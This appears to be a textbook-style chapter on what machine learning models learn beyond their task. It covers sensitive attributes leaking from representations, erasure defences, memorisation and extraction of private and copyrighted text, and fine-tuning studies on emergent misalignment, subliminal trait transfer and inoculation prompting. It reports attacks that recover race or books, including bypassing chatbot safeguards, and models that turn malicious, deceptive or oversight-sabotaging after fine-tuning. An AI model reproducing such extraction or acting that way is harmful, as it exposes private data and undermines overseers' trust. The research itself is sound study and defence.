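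In an earlier paper, *What Are Machine Learning Models Hiding?*, Shmatikov and Song plotted the features of a gender classifier at several depths. The plots showed faces grouped by race as well as gender in the lower layers, but only by gender in the top layer. Such plots reduce many dimensions to two, so the features may still encode race even when the plot doesn't show it. The attacks described above recovered race from the last layer before the output.

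Song and Shmatikov suspect that varied training data contribute to the problem. A gender classifier trained on images of 500 people moved further from its random starting point than one trained on the same number of images of 50 people. More varied faces may require more general features, which would reveal more. This remains a conjecture because the comparison measured how far the representations had moved, not what an attacker could infer from them.

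### Censoring the representation

Designers can try to remove an attribute during training, which researchers call censoring. In the adversarial version, a second network $D$ acts as a probe throughout training and tries to read the sensitive attribute $s$ from the representation $z$. The layers $E$ that produce $z$, and the classifier $C$ that predicts the label $y$ from it, are trained against $D$:

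$$\min_{E,\,C}\;\max_{D}\;\mathbb{E}\big[-\log p_C(y \mid z) + \gamma \log p_D(s \mid z)\big], \qquad z = E(x)$$

The first term is the ordinary loss. The second is high when $D$ succeeds, so making $D$ fail lowers the total, and $\gamma$ sets the weight of this second term. A different method, information-theoretic censoring, penalises an estimate of how much $z$ reveals about $s$ and about the input in general.

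| Data | Task accuracy: none / adversarial / information-theoretic | Attribute accuracy: none / adversarial / information-theoretic |
|---|---|---|
| UTKFace (race) | 90.4% / 90.2% / 88.2% | 62.2% / 53.3% / 53.3% |
| FaceScrub (identity) | 98.8% / 97.9% / 97.7% | 33.7% / 30.2% / 10.6% |
| Scenes (scene type) | 91.4% / 90.8% / 89.8% | 31.0% / 12.6% / 2.3% |
| Tweets (author) | 76.2% / 58.0% / not tested | 38.5% / 34.3% / not tested |

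On UTKFace, adversarial censoring barely reduced task accuracy, but race could still be predicted at well above the guessing rate of 42.5%. On tweets, it lowered task accuracy by 18 points and hid little of the sensitive information. Increasing $\gamma$ didn't solve the problem, and on UTKFace it even made race easier to predict.

Song and Shmatikov then built an attack to undo the censoring. The attacker trains one model to recognise race from photographs and a small network to convert censored representations into ones like those the race model produces. This raised accuracy at predicting race from 53.3% to 59.4%, close to the 62.2% reached without censoring. The network's only input is the censored representation, so the information it recovered must have survived the censoring.

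Scene types are a counterexample to the paper's broad conclusion that censoring cannot suppress such information. Information-theoretic censoring reduced the attack's accuracy to 2.3%, compared with 1.4% for guessing, and lowered the model's accuracy on its intended task by 1.6 points. The new attack raised the 2.3% only to 3.1%.

Repurposing is harder to block because an attacker can start from any layer. On FaceScrub, censoring only the last layer reduced gender accuracy by less than one point, but models repurposed from lower layers still beat models trained from scratch by more than five points. Strongly censoring the first convolutional layer blocked repurposing but also cut gender accuracy by 45 points, to the level of guessing.

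Censoring also requires designers to list the attributes in advance and to have training data in which those attributes vary. The classifiers trained on a single race still revealed race, but their designers would have had no examples of other races to use in censoring it.

### Attributes in face recognition templates

A face recognition system computes a list of numbers, called a template, from each person's photograph and stores it. It recognises somebody by comparing a new template with the stored ones. In *Beyond Identity*, Terhörst, Fährmann and colleagues (2020) tested what else the templates contain in two widely used systems, FaceNet and ArcFace. FaceNet's templates have 128 numbers and ArcFace's have 512.

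The researchers trained a classifier to predict 113 attributes from the templates alone. They called an attribute easily predictable if accuracy, averaged equally over people with and without it, exceeded 90%. They called it predictable if accuracy exceeded 90% only on the half of predictions the classifier was most confident about. Thirty-nine attributes were easily predictable and another 35 were predictable.

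| Attribute (dataset) | FaceNet | ArcFace |
|---|---|---|
| Male (CelebA) | 98.9% | 98.4% |
| Eyeglasses (CelebA) | 97.3% | 90.6% |
| Wearing a hat (CelebA) | 95.4% | 92.8% |
| Black (LFW) | 95.3% | 63.2% |
| Asian (LFW) | 95.5% | 66.2% |

Gender and race help to distinguish one person from another, so it is not very surprising that a recognition system's templates encode them. Glasses and hats are more surprising, because the system should identify people whether or not they are wearing them. However, a person's templates with and without a hat can be similar enough to match and still differ in a consistent way.

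The count of 74 is generous because each attribute was graded on the better of the two systems, so "Black" counts as easily predictable despite ArcFace's 63.2%. Attributes in both datasets, such as "male", also count twice. ArcFace's low figures for race may reflect a shortage of training data rather than a lack of information in its templates, since Terhörst and colleagues had discarded about half of the labels in that dataset as unreliable.

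### Race in chest X-rays

*Reading Race* (Banerjee, Bhimireddy et al., 2021) found that neural networks can be trained to predict patients' self-reported race from chest X-rays, which radiologists can't do. The networks identified Black patients with an AUC of 0.97 to 0.99, and 0.96 to 0.98 on X-rays from hospitals that had not supplied the training data.

These networks learned race because the researchers trained them to predict it. In a separate experiment, the researchers tested for overlearning by training a network to detect disease, freezing it, and replacing its last layer with a new one trained to predict race. The AUC was 0.86 for Black patients, 0.84 for White patients and 0.80 for Asian patients.

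The researchers tested several explanations for how the networks trained on race could recognise it:

- Body mass index alone predicted race with an AUC of only 0.55, and the patients' diagnoses reached at most 0.61.
- Networks trained on images with the brightest pixels dimmed, to hide differences in bone density, still reached 0.94 to 0.96.
- Removing any one of nine squares of the image left the AUC at 0.90 or 0.91, so a marker in one corner can't explain the result. A single square from the top row was enough for 0.87 or 0.88.
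- Networks could still predict race from images filtered until the radiologists could no longer tell that they were X-rays.

None of these explained the performance, although a combination of weak cues might. The information seems to be spread throughout the image, which makes it hard to remove before training.

Banerjee and colleagues concluded that disease models are likely to learn cues related to race and "incorporate these cues in their decision making". The experiment with the frozen network doesn't support the claim that the models use these cues in their decisions. Glocker, Jones and colleagues (2021) explain why with an example in *Algorithmic encoding of protected characteristics in image-based models for disease detection*. Suppose a representation has two numbers, one for colour and one for shape, and the last layer uses only the one for colour. A new last layer could classify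 shape perfectly, although shape has no effect on the original model's answers.

They say a positive result from this kind of test is necessary but not sufficient to show that a model uses race. They also studied the gaps in disease detection accuracy that other researchers had reported between racial groups. Part of the gap disappeared when they resampled the test patients to correct for differences in age, disease rates and group size. Unequal error rates alone therefore don't prove that the models use race, though this result doesn't rule it out.

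### Present, used or extractable

The dispute over the X-rays involves separate claims about an attribute, and each requires its own evidence.

| Claim | What would support it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The attribute is present in the representation | A probe beats guessing on new cases | Race in a disease model, AUC 0.80 to 0.86 |
| The model uses it for its answer | The answers change when the attribute, or its link to the label, changes | Pneumonia networks trained with different disease rates at each hospital |
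| Someone can extract it | An attack works with the access and data that a real attacker would have | Race from an intercepted representation, 62.2% |

Whether an attacker can extract a sensitive attribute that a representation contains depends on what the attacker can see. Someone who receives only the detector's answer, "face" or "no face", has almost no information to work with. Song and Shmatikov's attacker has the representation, can run the layers that produced it on other photographs, and has thousands of labelled examples. Terhörst and colleagues similarly assumed a large collection of templates with known attributes.

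A common objection to all these experiments is that a strong probe may itself learn to detect the attribute. If a representation were just a scrambled copy of the photograph, a deep enough probe could unscramble it and work out the person's race, even though the model had never computed anything about race. The objection applies to Song and Shmatikov's attack network and Terhörst and colleagues' classifier, because both had hidden layers of their own. It is weaker against Banerjee and colleagues, who trained only one new layer.

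The objection matters to the claim that training taught the model about race. Glocker and colleagues tested two baselines, an untrained network and one trained only on everyday photographs.

This objection matters little for privacy. A probe can contain general knowledge about how faces vary, but anything it reveals about a particular person must come from that person's representation. An attacker can also use the strongest probe available.

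### What linear erasure guarantees

Designers can edit a trained model's representations instead of retraining it. *LEACE* (2023), short for "least-squares concept erasure", describes a method for doing this. The method is meant to achieve linear guardedness, which means that no linear probe can predict the attribute with a lower average loss than a probe that ignores the representation and gives everyone the same answer. The guarantee covers every convex loss, including the logarithmic loss used to train most classifiers.

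Linear guardedness holds exactly when every group has the same average representation. Equal averages are sufficient because a linear probe then can't do better than a constant answer. The probe's average output for a group equals its output for the group's average representation, so its average output is the same for every group. With a convex loss, the average loss over a group can't be lower than the loss at that average output, so always giving that output does at least as well as the probe.

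For an attribute with two values, let $c$ be the difference between the two groups' averages, $\mu$ the overall average and $\Sigma$ the matrix that records how the numbers in the representation vary together. If $\Sigma$ is invertible, the LEACE formula reduces to

$$r(x) = x - \frac{c^\top \Sigma^{-1}(x-\mu)}{c^\top \Sigma^{-1} c}\; c$$

If $x$ moves from one group's average to the other's, it changes by $c$ and the fraction changes by exactly 1, so the formula subtracts the whole difference and the two averages coincide. Many other edits would also make them coincide, but LEACE changes the representations least, measured by mean squared distance.

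Groups with equal averages can still differ in other ways. Suppose one number in the representation is 0 for every man and either −1 or +1, equally often, for women. Both averages are 0, so a linear probe trained in the usual way gives this number no weight. A nonlinear probe can square it and identify everyone's gender correctly. Even a single cut-off that labels everyone above 0.5 a woman would be right 75% of the time if there were equal numbers of men and women. The guarantee doesn't rule this out because it covers average loss, not accuracy.

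Erasing an attribute can also test whether a model uses it, as in amnesic probing. *LEACE* applies its erasure at every layer of a language model to measure how much the model relies on parts of speech. Unchanged performance would not rule out that the model uses the attribute, because it may still be using it in a nonlinear way.

### Erasure in recent foundation models

*Erasing the Wrong Thing* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested LEACE on foundation models, large models that developers reuse for many tasks. Hospitals increasingly share these models' representations of images instead of the images. The paper cites studies from 2025 and 2026 that found patients' demographic attributes in representations of chest X-rays and that representations of brain scans allow similar inferences.

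One experiment tested LEACE on photographs of celebrities, using four image models, including CLIP and SigLIP. In each of 85 pairs of attributes, such as smiling and high cheekbones, the researchers treated one as the permitted task and the other as sensitive. After LEACE was applied to the sensitive attribute, linear probes had an average AUC of 0.54 to 0.55 on new photographs, close to guessing, while nonlinear probes reached 0.86 to 0.90. The attributes only stand in for sensitive ones, but the experiment shows that LEACE hides little from a nonlinear attacker.

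A more realistic experiment used 19,237 chest X-rays. The task was to detect pneumothorax (a collapsed lung), and the sensitive attribute was whether the patient had a chest tube, which reveals past treatment. Of the images with a tube, 88% showed a pneumothorax, compared with 11% of those without. The diagnosis alone therefore predicts whether there is a tube with an AUC of 0.886, calculated with the same formula as for the hospitals in the pneumonia study.

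Before erasure, a linear pneumothorax classifier's score separated patients with tubes from those without with an AUC of 0.909. If the score had reflected only the diagnosis, this AUC could not have exceeded 0.886, apart from chance variation. The classifier was therefore probably using the tube as a shortcut, although patients with tubes may also have had larger collapses that were easier to see.

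LEACE made this classifier much worse. Let $d$ be the average gap in score between patients with and without pneumothorax, and suppose that it is the same with and without a tube. Let $m_1$ and $m_0$ be the average scores of patients without pneumothorax, with and without a tube respectively. Erasure forces the two tube groups to have equal averages:

$$m_1 + 0.88\,d = m_0 + 0.11\,d \quad\Rightarrow\quad m_1 - m_0 = -0.77\,d$$

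Any linear score with this constant gap must therefore be lower for patients with tubes, by about three quarters of the gap between sick and healthy patients. In the experiment, LEACE made treated collapses harder to detect than untreated ones, and the classifier's AUC fell from 0.907 to 0.731.

The erasure didn't hide the tube either. The strongest attack detected it with an AUC of 0.804 across all patients. Taken alone, that figure looks safe, because the diagnosis by itself predicts the tube with an AUC of 0.886. But among patients with the same diagnosis, the attack still had an AUC of 0.771, compared with 0.870 before erasure.

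He and colleagues propose erasing the difference between patients with and without tubes within each diagnosis. This raised the classifier's AUC to 0.865 and left the attack's AUC at 0.767, so it recovered most of the lost accuracy without making the attack noticeably more successful. The estimate for patients with a tube but no pneumothorax is uncertain because the dataset has only 170 such images. An older defence, which subtracts the overall average difference between the groups, raised the AUC of a nonlinear attack within diagnoses by 0.07 to 0.14 compared with no defence.

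Better erasers may narrow the gap between linear and nonlinear attackers, but they can't make every useful representation private. *The Fundamental Limits of Least-Privilege Learning* (2024) proves that, in realistic settings where the task labels are inherently uncertain, any representation useful for its task also leaks information about other attributes. Where nonlinear attacks are a concern, He and colleagues recommend either nonlinear erasure within each diagnosis, which they didn't build, or controls outside the model, such as restricting who receives the representations and how they may use them.

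## Language models that learn more than their training task

An attacker needs access to a face detector's internal representation to extract information the detector learned beyond its task, but a language model can reveal such information in its answers, including passages from private emails or copyrighted books. Language models can also learn behaviour beyond their training task. For example, fine-tuning a chatbot on one narrow task may change how it answers questions on unrelated subjects.

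A language model takes text and assigns a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or part of a word. Its loss on a training text is the sum of $-\log_2 p$ over the tokens in the text, where $p$ is the probability the model assigned to each token. Learning grammar and common facts lowers the loss on most texts, but it doesn't help with a random nine-digit number. If the model gives all ten digits equal probability at each position, the number adds $\log_2 10^9$, or about 29.9 bits, to the loss. The model can reduce this amount only by memorising the number.

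### Ranking a secret among its alternatives

In *The Secret Sharer*, Carlini, Liu and colleagues (2018) call memorisation unintended if a trained network may reveal training data that are irrelevant to its task and don't improve its accuracy. In one experiment, they added a sentence with a social security number to five megabytes of financial news and trained a small model on the result. When they gave the model the start of the sentence and the first few digits, it completed the number.

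They measure this kind of memorisation with canaries, random secrets that researchers plant in the training data:

1. Choose a format, such as "The random number is" followed by nine digits. Fill in the digits at random and add the sentence to the training data one or more times.
2. Train the model in the usual way.
3. Calculate the probability that the model assigns to each candidate that fits the format, and rank the candidates from most to least likely.

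The canary's exposure is

$$\text{exposure} = \log_2 |\mathcal{R}| - \log_2 \text{rank}$$

where $|\mathcal{R}|$ is the number of candidates. With a million candidates, a canary at rank 1 has an exposure of about 19.9 bits, the maximum. At rank 1,000 it has about 10 bits. A canary that never appeared in the training data would typically rank about halfway down the list, which gives 1 bit.

A secret can have high exposure even if the model is unlikely to output it. In one test, the canary ranked first among a billion candidates and was 15 times as likely as the runner-up, but the model gave the whole sentence a probability of only about 1 in 25,000. An attacker who can compare candidates would find the number, even though an ordinary user would probably never see it.

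Exposure values are comparable only between secrets with the same number of candidates. Carlini and colleagues trained models on the emails of individual employees of the energy company Enron and extracted three of ten real credit card and social security numbers. They extracted a social security number with an estimated exposure of 32 but not a credit card number with an exposure of 36, because credit card numbers are longer and so have far more candidates.

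Stopping training before the model overfits doesn't prevent the problem. In a test on a small dataset, exposure rose as the model improved on held-out text and peaked when held-out performance was best. Weight decay and dropout, two standard ways of discouraging overfitting, had no significant effect on exposure.

Researchers still use the measure. *Secrets Everywhere* (2026) applies it to models that predict people's movements. *Unmasking the Secret Code* (2026) applies it to fine-tuned language models, where it can reveal slight memorisation even if the canary never appears in the generated text.

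### Books in open and deployed models

Developers may want a chatbot to recite a famous speech, but they are less likely to want it to reproduce a whole novel. In *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025) looked for memorised text in 14 models whose parameters anyone can download. They used 200 books from Books3, a pirated collection that several developers included in their training data.

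The researchers gave each model 50 tokens from a book and calculated the probability $p$ that it would continue with exactly the next 50. They counted a passage as extracted if $p$ was at least 0.1%. This threshold is demanding because $p$ is a product of 50 probabilities. Even if a model gave each correct token a probability of 90%, $p$ would be only $0.9^{50}$, or about 0.5%.

Meta's Llama 3.1 70B had memorised about 0.6% of randomly chosen Books3 passages, but it had memorised nearly all of George Orwell's *1984* and the first Harry Potter novel. The low average hid these books, just as a detector's overall accuracy can hide poor performance on a subset of cases. The table shows how much of each book lay in passages the model would reproduce at least 1% or at least 50% of the time.

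| Model | Harry Potter, at least 1% | Harry Potter, at least 50% | *Sandman Slim*, at least 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 90.9% | 43.3% | 0.4% |
| Llama 1 65B | 25.5% | 4.4% | 0.3% |
| Pythia 12B | 0.4% | 0.1% | 0.3% |

A good language model might guess some passages without having seen them, so the researchers also tested books published after Llama's training data ended. No passage came close to the threshold except copyright notices and popular quotations. In one Books3 novelty check with Phi 4, which was not trained on whole copyrighted books, only widely copied quotations passed. These controls make chance an implausible explanation for the Harry Potter result.

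Such copying also occurs in commercial chatbots, although companies add safeguards that might prevent it. In *Extracting books from production language models*, Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026) tested four models in August and September 2025. They recovered 95.8% of the first Harry Potter novel from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 76.8% from Gemini 2.5 Pro, 70.3% from Grok 3 and 4.0% from GPT-4.1. They had to bypass safeguards in Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4.1 but not in the other two.

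Most of their attempts on copyrighted books recovered no more than 10% of the text. They also used different settings for each model and mainly reported the most successful run, so the figures don't rank the models by risk. The results show that safeguards in 2025 didn't reliably stop extraction, although newer models have since replaced these four.

Ahmed and colleagues counted only nearly exact passages of at least 100 words. Cooper (2026) argues in *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright* that a looser criterion can greatly inflate the result, citing another study, *Alignment Whack-a-Mole*. That study reported that fine-tuned models could reproduce up to 85–90% of a book, but it counted matches as short as five words. It also generated roughly 100 times as much text as the book contained, which gave common phrases many chances to match. Its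 prompts included detailed summaries that could leak the book's wording, and it had no control with books the models had never seen.

The usual minimum is 50 tokens, or about 37 words. Cooper, who co-wrote both book studies above, accepts that the disputed study's longest matches, which ran to hundreds of words, were genuine extraction. But Cooper objects to using five-word matches to claim that a model has memorised most of a book.

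### Deduplication and differential privacy

Deduplication removes repeated material from the training data, and experiments that vary the number of copies suggest that this should reduce memorization. Carlini and colleagues planted canaries in the training data for Google's Smart Compose, which suggests how to finish sentences in emails. Canaries that made up about one in a billion sequences had negligible exposure. When a canary appeared 10,000 times, its exposure reached about 10, meaning the model rated it about 1,000 times as likely as a random alternative.

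Removing duplicate documents from the training data does not always prevent memorisation. A small model trained on financial news fully memorised a nine-digit number that appeared in its data only once, probably because training passed over the same text many times. Removing duplicates also leaves in any quotation that appears in many different documents.

Differential privacy instead limits how much any one record can affect the trained model. A randomised training algorithm $A$ is $(\varepsilon, \delta)$-differentially private if

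$$\Pr[A(D) \in S] \leq e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[A(D') \in S] + \delta$$

for any two datasets $D$ and $D'$ that differ in one record, and any set $S$ of possible models. If $\varepsilon$ is 0.65 and $\delta$ is negligible, including somebody's record can at most roughly double the probability of any outcome.

To achieve this, the algorithm calculates the change that each training example would make to the parameters, shrinks any change above a fixed size, and adds random noise. Carlini and colleagues tested the method on their small model with one canary:

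| Training | $\varepsilon$ | Loss on held-out text | Estimated exposure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | No guarantee | 1.17 | 31.0 |
| Private, very little noise | $10^9$ | 1.26 | 2.8 |
| Private, more noise | 5.26 | 1.41 | 1.8 |
| Private, most noise | 0.65 | 1.69 | 1.1 |

Even a tiny amount of noise, with an $\varepsilon$ of a billion, nearly eliminated the measured exposure, although an $\varepsilon$ that large guarantees nothing in practice. The strongest guarantee raised the held-out loss by 44%, and private training was 10 to 100 times slower. These figures come from a model with about 600,000 parameters, so they are a poor guide to how much the method would raise the loss or slow the training of a current chatbot.

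The guarantee also weakens when a secret appears in several records. Applying the inequality once for each of $k$ records replaces $\varepsilon$ with $k\varepsilon$. For a secret in 20 emails, an $\varepsilon$ of 0.65 becomes 13, and the limit rises from a factor of about 2 to more than 400,000. Deduplication therefore makes differential privacy more useful.

### Harmful answers after training on insecure code

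Fine-tuning can also change behaviour unrelated to the fine-tuning task. Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 programming requests, each paired with code that contained a security flaw. The resulting model gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to programming, an effect they named "emergent misalignment". Unlike the agent that ran past the coin, this model learned the task it was trained on, but it also learned other behaviour. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025) repeats and extends the experiment.

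As a control, Wang and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on secure answers to the same requests. They also created 6,000 questions in each of eight other fields, including health, law and car maintenance, with correct, subtly wrong and obviously wrong answers. They then asked the fine-tuned models 44 questions on other subjects. An answer counted as misaligned only if it showed intent to harm or control people, or promoted illegal or unethical acts.

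No model trained on correct answers became misaligned, but every set of wrong answers produced misalignment. For example, a model trained on bad advice about cars suggested robbing a bank when asked for quick ways to make money. Subtly wrong advice had a slightly stronger effect than obviously wrong advice, and insecure code had a weaker effect than either. Wang and colleagues also cite experiments by Turner and colleagues in which a 14-billion-parameter model gave misaligned answers 40% of the time and coherent answers 99% of the time.

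A version of GPT-4o that had never had safety training also became broadly misaligned after fine-tuning, which suggests that fine-tuning did more than erase safety training. Before fine-tuning, this version gave misaligned answers 7% of the time, in a few narrow areas. Wang and colleagues tested whether the misalignment came from traces that the wrong answers carried of the model that wrote them. They used reinforcement learning, in which OpenAI's o3-mini produced its own answers and received only a score. Rewarding wrong answers still caused misalignment.

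Whether misalignment appears depends partly on the share of bad data. In mixtures of 6,000 examples, mild misalignment appeared when 25% of the health advice was wrong, but with code it appeared only when 75% was insecure.

### Persona features

Wang and colleagues looked for the internal change with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that approximates a representation $h$ as a weighted sum of directions:

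$$h \approx \sum_i a_i d_i$$

Most of the weights $a_i$ are zero for any given input, so each direction $d_i$, or feature, often corresponds to something that people can recognise. Their autoencoder had 2.1 million features. The search had three steps:

1. Run the original and fine-tuned models on the 44 questions and compare the average weight of each feature.
2. Select the 1,000 features whose weights rose most.
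3. Steer the model by replacing $h$ with $h + \alpha d_i$ and check whether its answers become more or less misaligned.

One of the ten features with the strongest effect, which Wang and colleagues call the "toxic persona" feature, responds mainly to the speech of morally questionable characters. Several others respond to sarcasm or satire. Adding the toxic persona direction made the original GPT-4o give misaligned answers, and subtracting it suppressed misalignment in the fine-tuned models. This is evidence that the feature affects the answers, which a successful probe alone would not provide.

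The proposed explanation is that a language model learns to imitate many kinds of character from its original training text. Bad advice is more probable from a malicious or sarcastic character, so strengthening that character lowers the fine-tuning loss, but it also makes the character's other habits more likely. The single toxic feature explains only part of the misbehaviour, however. Different datasets strengthened different combinations of features, and none of the features reproduced the full pattern of misbehaviour in any fine-tuned model.

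The feature might provide an early warning. Its weight rose with only 5% bad training data, when the 44 questions still revealed no misalignment. It also separated every misaligned model in the study from every aligned one. But Wang and colleagues had used some of those models to choose the feature, so a fairer test would use new ones.

### Why the broad rule may be easier to learn

At least two rules fit the insecure-code data: "write insecure code" and "behave maliciously in general". The training examples contain no questions about money or health, so training doesn't penalise the broad rule. This is another case of underspecification. *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology* (Graham, Stevinson and Barsheshat, 2026) summarises an explanation by Soligo and colleagues, who found that the broad, persona-level solution is easier for the model.

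The description-length formula from the discussion of simplicity bias shows how this could happen. Suppose the model already has a direction for malicious characters, so the broad rule only has to strengthen it. The narrow rule must also restrict the change to programming, which takes 500 extra bits to describe, but it predicts each training answer 0.05 bits better. Over 6,000 examples, this saves only 300 bits, so the broad rule gives the shorter total description.

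Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, looked for a narrower solution by changing the learning schedule. They found no strong run with better broad alignment at a similar or lower training loss. This fits Soligo and colleagues' explanation, but the study covered only one narrow fine-tuning task, and other training methods might still produce a narrow solution.

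### Traits passed on through number sequences

In emergent misalignment, a reviewer could find the insecure code in the dataset, but the data in subliminal learning contains nothing so obvious. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) describes the original experiment, in which Cloud and colleagues instructed one model, the teacher, to display a trait such as an obsession with cats, and had it continue sequences of numbers. They then fine-tuned another model, the student, on those sequences. The sequences contained no reference to cats, but the student sometimes named cats as its favourite animal and made cat jokes.

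Cloud and colleagues found the effect reliably in GPT-4o, the GPT-4.1 family, and the smaller Qwen2.5-7B. Other researchers found it in Gemma 3 4B. Researchers disagree about how the effect depends on the training method. The 2026 paper attributes it to LoRA (low-rank adaptation), a form of fine-tuning that saves computing resources by leaving the original weights fixed and training a small correction added to them. For a layer with a 4,000 × 4,000 table of weights, ordinary fine-tuning adjusts 16 million numbers, while LoRA at rank 8 trains two tables, one 4,000 × 8 and the other 8 × 4,000, with 64,000 numbers in total.

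If the paper is right, fine-tuning all the weights might avoid the problem. But the paper's experiments covered only open-weight models, because OpenAI doesn't disclose how its fine-tuning service works. So the paper's explanation is hard to check on the models where Cloud and colleagues found the effect most reliably.

### Political shifts from ordinary business data

Graham and colleagues tested whether harmless-looking data could also cause a broad change. They fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on 200 economics questions with factually defensible, academic answers that leaned either right or left. An automated judge then scored the political leaning of the model's answers on ten other subjects, such as criminal justice and the environment. The right-leaning data moved the average score 0.19 to the right, and the left-leaning data moved it 0.17 to the left. The researchers call this spread to other subjects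 "ideological generalisation". Answers to neutral questions, such as those about jigsaw puzzles, hardly changed.

Data that a company might use had nearly as large an effect. Fifty questions and answers on workplace policy, written in the style of a human resources consultant and focused on diversity, moved the model 0.15 to the left. Tone could matter even when the facts were right. A model trained on accurate food-safety advice in the voice of a wellness magazine became worse at challenging dangerous delusions, and its score fell from 0.74 to 0.58.

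When asked eight open questions about social groups, the model trained on right-leaning economics produced extreme content 28% of the time, compared with 0% for the original model. Eight questions are a small test, though, and the average shifts on other measures were modest. On OpinionsQA, an outside benchmark with a signed partisan score, the original model scored +0.05, the right-trained model +0.01 and the left-trained model +0.07. Gemma 3 12B shifted in the expected directions but by less than GPT-4.1.

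Putting five of the training examples in the original model's prompt usually moved its answers in the same direction as fine-tuning did, but less far on subjects other than economics. Developers could use this as a quick preview before they fine-tune, though it can miss problems. Fine-tuning sometimes caused a large shift on a subject where the examples in the prompt had caused none.

### Good examples in the wrong context

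An answer can be appropriate in one setting and harmful in another. In *Aligned Data Can Induce Misalignment via Context Confusion*, Bakman, Yaldiz and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned four small open models on 1,000 acceptable examples from one setting, then tested them on similar questions from a more sensitive setting. An automated judge scored the answers. The ranges cover the results for the four models.

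| Training examples | Test questions | Misaligned before | Misaligned after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selecting farm animals by sex | Equality between men and women | 0.6–3.4% | 29.2–51.1% |
| Keeping and sharing research data | Private data of app users | 0.2–2.4% | 11.9–31.2% |
| Risky acts by animals or soldiers | People's physical safety | 6.3–25.8% | 17.0–31.4% |

On a general test for emergent misalignment, none of the fine-tuned models gave misaligned answers more than 2% of the time, so a developer who ran only that test would miss the problem. Rewording the privacy questions reduced the effect but didn't eliminate it, so shared vocabulary explains only part of the effect.

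Bakman and colleagues trace the effect to similar representations. The reason is easiest to see in one layer that turns a representation $h$ into $hW$. Suppose one training step on a question with representation $h_t$ changes the weights by $-\eta\, h_t^\top g$, where $g$ measures how the loss depends on the layer's output and $\eta$ is the step size. The layer's output for any other question then changes by

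$$-\eta\,(h \cdot h_t)\, g$$

The change has the same direction $g$ as for the training question, and its size depends on how closely $h$ matches $h_t$. If a question about breeding cattle and one about hiring staff have similar representations, training on the first also changes the answer to the second. When the researchers made the two sets of representations less similar during fine-tuning, misalignment fell in most settings. The models still learned the training answers, though slightly less well.

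The researchers deliberately used test questions that resembled the training examples, so the rates in the table don't indicate how often context confusion happens by accident. In a more natural test, they selected 391 examples from Dolly, an existing public dataset. In each selected example, the right answer was to choose or reject one of several options. Training on these examples increased unfair answers about groups of people more than training on 391 random Dolly examples did.

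### Whether narrow fine-tuning is a fair test

Most of these experiments trained a model on only one narrow dataset. Graham and colleagues report that Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, argue that this is an unrealistic proxy for full training and recommend mixing in benign data. Full training covers many subjects, and examples from other subjects would penalise a rule such as "behave maliciously in general".

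Graham and colleagues tested this objection by adding one generic example for every economics example. The left-leaning model kept about half of its shift and still differed significantly from the original model on all ten subjects. The right-leaning model kept a significant shift on only two. The objection is partly right, since narrow data exaggerate the effect, but mixing in generic examples did not remove it in this experiment.

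More realistic training also gave milder results in one of Wang and colleagues' tests. A model trained to cheat on real programming tasks became more deceptive and more likely to sabotage oversight, but it did not become broadly misaligned. The objection applies less to companies that fine-tune a finished model on a small dataset of their own, because their training is narrow and closely resembles the experiments with business data.

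### Benign data and inoculation prompts

The choice of benign data can matter more than the amount. Bakman and colleagues added up to 4,000 general safety examples to their 1,000 examples about research data, but the model's answers about private data remained much worse than before fine-tuning. Adding just 50 good answers to questions about private data brought misalignment back to its original level. These answers showed the model where the behaviour was inappropriate, whereas the general examples did little to separate the two contexts. However, targeting examples this way requires developers to know in advance which contexts are at risk.

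Developers can also try to repair a model with further training. Wang and colleagues took the GPT-4o model trained on insecure code and trained it for another 35 steps of four examples each. Retraining on secure code reduced misaligned answers to 0.1%. Retraining on correct health advice reduced them to 0.5%, but that model remained more likely to write insecure code than the one retrained on secure code.

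*An Emergent Mirage* (2026) gives a reason to be cautious about such rapid recovery. In its experiments, a few good examples also seemed to reverse misalignment almost at once, but much of this effect came from differences in answer length. After the researchers evened out the lengths, they could again push the models in and out of misalignment repeatedly.

Inoculation prompting changes the training instructions but not the answers. Developers add to each training example an instruction that asks for the unwanted trait, such as "You are a malicious, evil assistant", and remove it when people use the model. The idea is that the instruction already makes the bad answers likely, so training does less to make the trait part of the model's default behaviour.

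*Inoculation Prompting: Instructing LLMs to misbehave...* (October 2025) describes a small test in which ordinary training made a model's answers both playful and brief, though the researchers wanted only the playfulness. When they asked for brevity in the training prompts, the model still learned almost all of the playfulness but almost none of the brevity.

The other paper, *Inoculation Prompting: Eliciting traits from LLMs...* (2025), applied the method to insecure code. The inoculated model rarely gave malicious answers by default, but the instruction "You are evil" easily brought them back. Even "You write secure code" brought some back, so a harmless instruction from a customer could trigger the behaviour inoculation had suppressed.

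## Whether the three kinds of failure can be kept apart

A chatbot that gives malicious advice after fine-tuning on insecure code fits two descriptions. One is that it learned more than intended, because the task was only about code. The other is that it learned the wrong category, because it follows the rule "behave maliciously" instead of the narrower rule "write insecure code". The choice of description makes little practical difference here, since the repair in both cases is to add training examples that separate the two rules. The choice can matter more with a face detector.

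### Cases that fit two labels

Suppose a detector meant for human faces also accepts animal faces. Its learned category $G$ is broader than the intended category $F$, so it has learned the wrong category. Somebody could also say it learned too much, because its designers didn't intend it to find animal faces.

These labels suggest different repairs. If the category is wrong, designers should add animal photographs labelled "no face". If the detector has learned too much, they might try to erase information about animals from its representation, as they might erase gender. That would make the problem worse, because the detector has to distinguish dogs from people to reject dogs. After linear erasure, any linear last layer would give human and animal faces the same average score.

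Designers can avoid this mistake by checking the detector's answers before examining its representation. If the surplus appears as wrong answers on the detector's own task, they should treat it as a case of learning the wrong category. Otherwise, they should treat it as a case of learning more than intended.

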